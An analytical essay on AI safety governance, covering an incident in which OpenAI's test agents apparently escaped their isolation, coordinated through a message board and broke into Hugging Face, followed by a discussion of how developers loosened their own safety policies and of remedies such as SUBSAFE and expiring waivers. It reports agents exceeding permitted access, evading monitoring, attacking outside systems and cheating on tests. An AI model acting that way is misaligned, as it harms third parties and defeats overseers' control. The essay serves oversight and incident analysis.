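Late on 4 July, the server failed under heavy use by the agents. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders now found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. It also blocked the route the agents had used to gain extra rights, and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

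This was a proper response to the problem as the responders understood it. Unlike NASA's managers with the O-rings, they fixed something before carrying on. But they treated the event only as a break-in through a faulty server, when it was also evidence about how the models behaved. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. The rebuild wiped the board, although no one had decided to remove it.

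Just after midnight on 8 July, Universal Time, agents were back on the internet. Later that day they had a new message board.

OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what that person had to check first. The approver seems to have had the authority to sign off but not the relevant information. The repair stopped the server from being misused in the old way, but someone who had known about the May observation could have asked on 7 July whether the same models would look for another way.

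### How OpenAI found out

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the company's internal network. It detected the agents because they had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. Investigators stopped the ExploitGym runs and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it confirmed that two of these matched credentials it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses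 that the company went a week without knowing about the breach. Almost eight weeks had passed since the late May observation.

Even then, stopping everything took time. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 29 July they found another version still running. This delay suggests that a responder who had wanted to stop the model everywhere could not have done so quickly. It doesn't excuse the advice of 27 June, because pausing a single test run is much easier than finding every copy of a model. OpenAI's promise to clarify who may stop a run, and who may approve restarting it, suggests that these rules had been unclear.

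### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have".

"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" implies that staff fell short of a standard, even an unwritten one. The summary also acknowledges more plainly that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident. The difference in wording may mean only that different people drafted the two documents. But while either view calls for better detectors, a company that believes "should" also has to ask why people who had detected the problem did not act.

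In late May, a team saw that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have, so "with the benefit of hindsight" is too generous a phrase for that part of the record. Hindsight was needed only to know that the same behaviour would lead to an attack on another company.

### The employees' emails

The *New York Times* reported around the end of September, in an article republished by the Indian news site DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. They raised concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. They also said that workers had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed those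 concerns or acted too slowly.

The two employees are unnamed because they did not have permission to speak publicly. The newspaper saw messages, which makes their account stronger than one from memory, but it did not publish them. The article gives no exact dates for the emails and doesn't identify the executives who answered them. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but that does not establish that either of them wrote the reply. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

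OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI continued to improve its security but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development. The article reports no denial of the exchange.

OpenAI's own findings support the employees on the central point. The company had invested in systems that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests in this incident. It had a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, because the filter would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. The monitors block nothing, so they could have run without changing the scores.

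OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so a monitor from May might have missed more. Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders found out what was happening, but the run continued.

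### Four explanations

**Normalisation of deviance** fits the 27 June decision best. The events of that day resembled one round of the cycle Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that all current leading models share, and says it has patched the vast majority of cases it has found. People who often see models cheat could easily take one more case for what Vaughan calls a routine signal.

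But normalisation also requires a precedent that people rely on, and the record contains no evidence that the responders in June knew about the observation in May, let alone that they treated it as proof that such behaviour was harmless. Two separate teams could each dismiss such behaviour once without lowering a shared standard.

The best explanation for the restart on 7 July is **structural secrecy**, in which the division of work keeps warning signs from the people who make decisions. OpenAI says the leaders of the response were not aware of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. It adds that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. The information needed to reach both security engineers, who look for holes and close them, and researchers who study model behaviour, who would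 want to know why the agents had been looking for holes.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of splitting warning signs between teams. Suppose staff start by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that agents are systematically escaping their limits, and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely if they are. Seeing one sign should raise the estimate to about 5 per cent, and seeing all three should raise it to about 56 per cent. If the company would stop its tests at 30 per cent, three teams that each saw one sign would all continue, while one person who saw all three would stop. The real signs overlapped because they concerned the same server, so together they should have raised the estimate somewhat less.

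Structural secrecy can't explain what happened on 27 June, however, because the people who gave the advice had the facts. If the newspaper's report is right, it can't explain the reply to the employees' emails either, because the executives had received the warning.

The emails are the main evidence for production pressure, and unusually direct evidence, because executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason. They are harder to connect to the decisions in June and July. The model that did most of the damage had no release date to meet, though the schedule may have affected how OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that played a smaller part. The quick restart after the outage is equally consistent with haste and with engineers believing they had fixed the fault. Production pressure is therefore a fairly good explanation for the lack of monitoring in the tests, but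 a much weaker one for why on-call staff let a particular run continue.

The last explanation is that OpenAI simply had weak security. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had grown very quickly and focused on beating its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training, but said other AI companies were not much better.

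Outside researchers gave the newspaper examples. In July, the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. Neither case involved the test environment, so both reveal more about OpenAI's habits than about this breach.

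OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested its isolation and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a serious defence for the first escape, but it does not cover everything. Many research tasks shared one set of credentials by design, and on 19 July agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a recent flaw that was already public. Weak security also does not explain why people continued the tests after seeing agents get out.

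The events of September help to separate these causes. By then everyone at OpenAI knew what escaped agents could do, so ignorance and habit should have mattered much less. Yet on 20 September a model in training again found a way to the internet, and a later review found more unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. The isolation was evidently still weak, but this time staff stopped the run within hours. OpenAI seems to have had problems with both its barriers and its response to warnings, and by September it had made more progress on its response.

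### Records that could settle the matter

OpenAI holds documents that would decide much of this, or at least narrow it down.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Notes behind the advice of 27 June | Whether staff cited earlier harmless cases (normalisation), a deadline (pressure) or neither |
| Earlier alerts from cyber tests | Whether staff had ever stopped a run, and how often such alerts had come to nothing |
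| Messages sent by the team in late May | Whether a manager received the warning; if so, structural secrecy explains less |
| Approval to restart on 7 July | Who gave it, and whether anyone asked what the agents had been doing |
| The employees' emails and the replies, with dates | Whether they concerned these tests, and whether the schedule was the only reason given |
| List of open security problems in spring 2026 | Whether OpenAI knew of the weak points and put off fixing them |

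The second record may be the most useful. If on-call staff had looked into fifty alerts of this kind and never stopped a run, letting a test continue had become the normal outcome. But if the alert of 27 June was the first of its kind, the same advice would look more like an honest mistake.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have examined such records, though the company did let two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spend six days on its premises investigating how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. All this happened in the week after the restart, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring missed a great deal.

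The investigators' stated dates run from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late May observation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood's website, describes 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The 27 June advice falls just inside the longer period, but it was a staff decision, and the investigators were studying agents.

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits. One complained that the investigators could answer only a list of seven questions, which excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Others objected that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although versions of it had taken part in the attack. Another wanted them to have the kind of access that America's transport accident investigators have. OpenAI did give the team about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and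 invited them back twice when two days proved too short. The investigators said OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. The main questions METR proposes are what drove the model to misbehave and how its training produced that motive. An investigation limited to these questions would find the cause of the escape, but not the reason the test was still running two weeks after the alert.

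### Whether the model had passed OpenAI's own limit

Four days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Fortune quoted several safety experts who believed that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development at that level.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the criteria supported that conclusion, since the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

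Johnson also saw room for dispute. One part of the threshold covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give deep control over a computer's operating system. The other part concerns new kinds of attack, and OpenAI's technical report has strengthened the critics' case on that point since July. The company wrote that its agents had found new flaws, worked together without human direction and successfully attacked "hardened production environments".

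A defender of OpenAI could argue that the threshold describes what one model can do, while this attack took hundreds of agents and far more computing time than a customer could buy. That argument is weak if anyone who obtained the model could also run hundreds of copies.

When Fortune asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI replied only that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. In September it named Astra as its first model at that level, which implies that it had not classified the July model as Critical. However, on 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the July model, much as the rule would have required.

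The argument matters more for what OpenAI was doing before 20 July than for what it did afterwards. ExploitGym was one of the tests meant to show whether a model had reached the threshold, so OpenAI was checking whether the model was dangerous by running it in an environment that was safe only if the model was not dangerous. One of the models that took over parts of OpenAI's network on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI says it trained the two differently in the later stages.

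OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High, the lower threshold, for cyberattacks. Under its framework, that rating should bring protections against a model misbehaving during heavy internal use. In February, critics had accused the company of skipping those protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. Johnson pointed out that the model behind the July attack clearly could, and asked where the safeguards were.

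### Test incidents at other developers

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The *New York Times* also lists Google. A security practitioner's post, *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, cites a 30 July notice in which Anthropic said it was investigating three incidents in its own cyber tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. The British government's testers at AISI also had an incident.

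Weak isolation is common, which suggests that OpenAI's culture isn't the whole explanation. Even an organisation that never hurries could put too much trust in an environment built for less capable models.

The *New York Times* writes that the models at Google, Meta and Anthropic attacked other systems without their developers' knowledge. If so, those companies failed to detect their gaps, as with Anthropic's missing filters on contractor chats, rather than knowingly accepting them. OpenAI also didn't know about its agents' attack while it was happening, but its staff had seen the agents break their limits weeks earlier and let the work continue. Nothing comparable has come out about the other three companies.

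That may be partly because OpenAI has told the public more. We know about the advice of 27 June only because the company published it, and a developer that had released only a two-page notice would look better than OpenAI. The same problem affects the newspaper's finding that OpenAI's models have been involved in more known worrying incidents than any other developer's. OpenAI searched millions of its models' past runs after July, and a company that searches harder will find more. To compare the developers fairly, we would need to know how many alerts each of them received during its tests and how often somebody stopped the work.

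## Changing or reinterpreting the rule instead of closing the gap

An organisation can close a known safety gap by improving its safeguards. It can instead weaken the rule or decide that the rule doesn't cover the case at hand, which leaves no defect to log.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy contains a small example. The policy called for dangerous-capability tests every three months, and staff had finished the latest round three days late. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval encouraged rushed ones. That reasoning is plausible, but missing the interval by three days is weak evidence for doubling it. The review listed four shortfalls, and Anthropic's response to three of them included changing the policy's wording.

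In the cycle Vaughan described at NASA, the written standard stayed the same and hardly anyone noticed the working standard changing. When an AI developer changes a safety rule, people draft and approve the new text, and the company often publishes it with a date and a list of changes, which lets outsiders compare the versions. But a written change also weakens the position of employees who object, because they can only argue that the old rule was better. In 1978, the engineers at Marshall could still appeal to the accepted rules for designing seals.

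### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, split this commitment in two. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding. For models that dramatically speed up AI research, for example, they include security against the strongest plausible attackers, including state-backed ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

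A narrower promise to delay survives in an appendix. It covers two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

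The most likely situation falls between these two. Several companies are close together, and at least one is careless or nobody can tell how careful it is. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but it writes that it would strongly consider it.

The old rule was close to having an effect when Anthropic replaced it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so it can't have rewritten the policy just to avoid giving that explanation.

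A smaller change, in May 2025, came even closer to a release. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model, but it already excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic cited no new finding and could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

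Anthropic has also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and if the speed-up plausibly comes largely from automation. In July 2026, the company added that the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures, close enough to two that a small change in the definition could decide whether the threshold was met. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the redefinition, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

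Despite the narrower definition, Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against the suspicion that it would keep moving the threshold to avoid crossing it. The consequences are less clear, because some of the policy's strictest duties, including outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply to particular models that cross the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, states that Anthropic does not think this model has crossed it, "though this assessment is uncertain."

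### OpenAI's competitor clause

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The version of 15 April 2025 allows the release of a model with High capability if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI stopped evaluating models specifically for their ability to persuade people, where recent models had reached medium risk.

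Under the new version, OpenAI also "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

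The condition about more protective safeguards is weak on its own if it means more protective than the competitor's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks and a competitor's stop 60 per cent. The first company could lower its own to 61 per cent and still be more protective, although attacks on its model would succeed 39 times as often as before. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The duty to announce an adjustment is easier for outsiders to enforce, because they would notice if a safeguard disappeared without an announcement.

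OpenAI published the clause one day before it released o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder notes that the clause also followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI assessed both models as below High, so it did not need the change to release them.

The clause was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026, since OpenAI seems not to have published a replacement framework by then. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching the thresholds (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 1 September it still used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical. At the end of that month it published guidelines for safer training and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI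 plans to make training AI models safer*).

The old framework left open the hardest question, which was how to respond to a Critical model. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards such a model needed when it already had one and wanted to sell it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also keep a rule's wording and argue about what it means. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of measures, including safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and action against abusers.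 Most of these protect against people who misuse a model.

The Midas Project claimed that the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. The group accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said this reading was wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it required these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. No regulator seems to have ruled on the complaint.

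The watchdog's reading fits better with the blog post on the 2025 framework, which described cyber ability as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, when only its own reading allowed the release to go ahead as planned. Still, ambiguous rules are common, and OpenAI may have intended that reading from the start.

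OpenAI also treated the two kinds of ability differently. It took precautions against hacking without proof that the model was dangerous at it, but when it lacked proof that the model could work alone for long periods, it concluded that the extra safeguards weren't needed. In the system card, OpenAI advertised the model as able to "take on long-running tasks". Such tasks differ from long-range autonomy because a user can steer the model during them, but they are similar enough that a cautious reviewer would have wanted evidence before ruling autonomy out.

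The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* files the case under "evading the rules" and argues that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group's tracker collects changes and violations, so it can't show how often companies kept their commitments to their own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

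California's law may also give companies a reason to put less into their own frameworks, since a company can break the law by breaking its framework. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes its older framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has complained that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal use.

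### The developers' case

Developers defend changes like these by arguing that the early rules were guesses, that the evidence has improved, and that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful firms.

The early rules were guesses. Anthropic's first policy required tests to leave a sixfold margin, so that they would give a warning well before a growing model became dangerous. By 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods, and keeping a rule that staff could not apply would have helped nobody. It also decided that reaching an early threshold, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

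But guesses should be too lax about as often as they are too strict. If each correction were equally likely to go either way, the chance that six in a row would all loosen the rules is 1 in 64. Anthropic's record is less one-sided. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and in 2025 one for models that could help a state's weapons programme. Since then, it has mostly loosened the conditions for going ahead while adding requirements for reporting and outside review. One reason may be that everyone notices when an overly strict rule delays a product, while a lax rule causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

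Some of the evidence has improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to search for ways around its bioweapon filters. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of having the system at least match the outside hackers it pays for finding weaknesses, ahead of a January deadline. But on the most important thresholds, the evidence has become harder to interpret, as Anthropic wrote in February. If measurements become less reliable as the danger gets closer, that is a reason for wider margins.

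New evidence can also lead a company to tighten its rules. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which took about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument against pausing unilaterally is the strongest of the three, because it would hold even if the old rules had been correct. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. A company that paused would then give up a great deal and might make the world less safe.

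Anthropic concedes in the same document that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm commitment because of something it expected to happen. It could have kept the pledge and added an exception that required it to show the situation had arisen. Every developer can also make the same argument at the same time. If five companies each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they add about two points.

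Recent events have weakened the claim that no developer can stop alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Soon after its stock market debut in November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution that no incident had prompted, and that the share price was up 8 per cent. A developer could fairly reply that six weeks is not an open-ended pause, but a company could still promise a pause of limited length in advance.

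Calvin listed the new policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by citing decisions in which the company had given something up, such as delaying Mythos and filtering heavily for biological risks. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but the original pledge was meant to hold even if the company's intentions changed.

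Anthropic's longer-term answer is rules that apply to everyone. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). The framework would address the problem directly if governments or competitors adopted it.

### Telling learning from retreat

A company that changes a rule because it has learned something should be able to name the finding that changed its mind, and that finding should be one it didn't have when it wrote the rule. "Our models are now near the threshold" doesn't count, because the rule was written for that situation.

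The timing of a rule change just before a release is weaker evidence of production pressure than it seems. If a company releases a model every two months, a rule change made at a random time has about a 13 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a release. It matters more whether the change made that particular release easier.

It also matters who approved the change and whether they could have refused. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Formally, the board could therefore remove the Trust's say over Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk after only consulting the Trust.

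Finally, a company that drops a safeguard should replace it with something that covers the same danger. A report can't fully replace a pause, because publishing it doesn't stop anything.

| Change | New evidence cited | Timing | Approval | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | None | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | Board, after consulting the Trust | None |
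| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause, February 2026 | Experience with measuring; the competitive problem was a forecast | Two weeks after it reported trouble ruling out a threshold | Board, after consulting the Trust | Risk Reports, public goals, some outside review |
| OpenAI adds the competitor clause, April 2025 | None, as it provides for a future event | One day before releases that did not need it | Unclear | Four conditions on its use |
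| OpenAI reads the safeguards clause narrowly, February 2026 | None that the model lacked autonomy | With the release it affected | Unclear | Other safeguards, mostly against misuse |

OpenAI's interpretation of the GPT-5.3-Codex clause fares worst in this comparison. Even if the clause's drafters had always intended that interpretation, the company published it when it was most useful and based it on missing evidence.

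Anthropic's version 3.0 is mixed. The company seems to have learned that it could not specify safeguards years ahead, and its new reports have already been somewhat useful, because METR saw the unredacted figures and disagreed publicly. But Anthropic weakened its commitment on when to stop, and no new safeguard does the same job. The change to the insider rule was much smaller and possibly correct, but Anthropic should have made it months earlier or explained why it couldn't wait.

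The competitor clause is a permission that OpenAI has not yet used, so it is mostly too early to judge. The rewrite of the whole framework looks more like learning, because it followed a serious incident and OpenAI tightened its practice before changing the text. Once the new version is out, it will be useful to check whether it would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back in September.

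## What keeps accepted gaps from becoming permanent

A remedy has to interrupt the cycle of review, acceptance and safe flight that Vaughan described at NASA. The most ambitious remedies take the decision to accept a gap away from the people who have to meet the deadline.

### Authority independent of the schedule

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, grew out of a known safety gap. The USS Thresher, launched in 1960, had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggested more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. She sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy believed at least one joint had failed and flooded the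 engine room, according to the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* to Congress (2003).

The US Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it surface in an emergency. Three independent offices share responsibility. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. The technical authority, made up of specialists the Navy has formally empowered to decide technical questions, sets the requirements and approves any waiver. A safety office audits everyone who does the work. A programme manager who is running late therefore can't waive a requirement without persuading someone who isn't responsible for the delivery date.

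SUBSAFE also requires written evidence for every job, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without it, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Anyone who opens a certified system has to sign for the work and for the tests that follow. Boeing had a similar rule for its door plugs, but the Navy's auditors also inspect a sample of the installed equipment and watch work in progress.

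The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. According to *SUBSAFE*, a presentation for NASA managers (Lloyd, 2006), it had lost only one more by 2006, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This comparison is biased in the programme's favour, because five of the 16 losses came between 1941 and 1944 and others involved very early submarines. The Navy lost three submarines in the roughly 18 years between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE, and one in the 43 years after that. If the rate had not changed, the chance that at most one of those four losses would fall in the later period would be about 8 per cent. So the rate probably fell, but better submarines may explain part of the improvement.

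A safety programme can protect the submarines it has certified and still leave a known gap open on the others. The Navy says that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of the Scorpion, but an account in the Congressional Record (1999) gives reasons to include her in the programme's record. According to that account, she had received only a reduced overhaul, and leaking valves had restricted her to 300 feet, 200 feet less than the SUBSAFE limit. There was a warning that delaying the work another year "could seriously jeopardize the Scorpion material readiness". After the loss, the Navy claimed that she had been in excellent condition.

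In 1984, the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole SUBSAFE programme, and the reviews that followed found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this without losing another submarine, although incidents with SUBSAFE parts and the loss of Challenger added urgency. An independent authority can still become complacent after success, so somebody has to audit it too.

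NASA was already studying SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia, its second shuttle. The NASA/Navy *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated about six weeks before the accident, describes NASA's plan to send observers to a SUBSAFE audit. The accident investigators later recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, approve every waiver, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA adopted a version of this, funded separately from the projects.

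Under the new arrangement, technical authority gave objectors a hearing at the top of NASA, but it did not let them block a launch. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, and the shuttle flew safely in July. Unlike the officials who authorised Challenger's launch, he knew about the objections and took responsibility for rejecting them.

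The 22 shuttle missions that NASA flew without a loss after the Columbia accident are weak evidence that the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss would have been 68 per cent.

Engineers understand pipe joints far better than anyone understands large AI models, so AI developers can't copy SUBSAFE's requirements, but they could copy its division of authority now. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had seven outside experts grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C minus. The index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently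 of the executives. The grades rest largely on what companies disclose, so they reflect formal powers better than how people use those powers.

### Waivers that run out

An expiry date stops people from using an old acceptance to justify a new one. When NASA lost Columbia, it had 3,233 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could kill the crew. Investigators found that NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

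The number also shows why an organisation should assess its waivers together. If each waived part had a one in a million chance of destroying the shuttle on any flight, a manager could reasonably approve any one waiver. But if the failures were independent, all 3,233 waivers together would add a risk of about 1 in 310 per flight, which nobody had approved.

A request for more time can reveal weak safety controls if it prompts a new inspection. In 1969 the Navy received a request to let the submarine Queenfish operate for an extra year before her overhaul. Instead of relying on her record, it tested and inspected her again. The results were surprisingly poor, and the Navy concluded that SUBSAFE's controls were not strong enough, according to Lloyd. It added a schedule of regular inspections, and a submarine's permission to operate without restrictions now depends on them.

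An organisation can go further and require more senior approval at each renewal. At the invented chemical depot, the site manager could have allowed the tank to be filled without a working alarm for two weeks. The regional director would have had to approve a second extension, and the chief executive, who would probably have asked why nobody had ordered the part, a third. The case for this rule rests more on reasoning than on data. Its weakness is that senior people tend to know less about the equipment. For example, the official who signed the O-ring waiver in 1983 worked at headquarters, far from the engineers.

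Managers can also avoid a difficult renewal by closing the item or letting the date pass. The US Navy runs SUBSAFE, yet it kept destroyers based in Japan at sea with expired certificates. An expiry date works only if the permission ends automatically when nobody renews it.

Each AI model release has its own system card, which can make it hard to see how old a gap is. OpenAI accepted some loss of monitorability with GPT-6 Astra and again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Under a rule requiring more senior approval each time a gap is accepted again, the second acceptance would have gone to the board.

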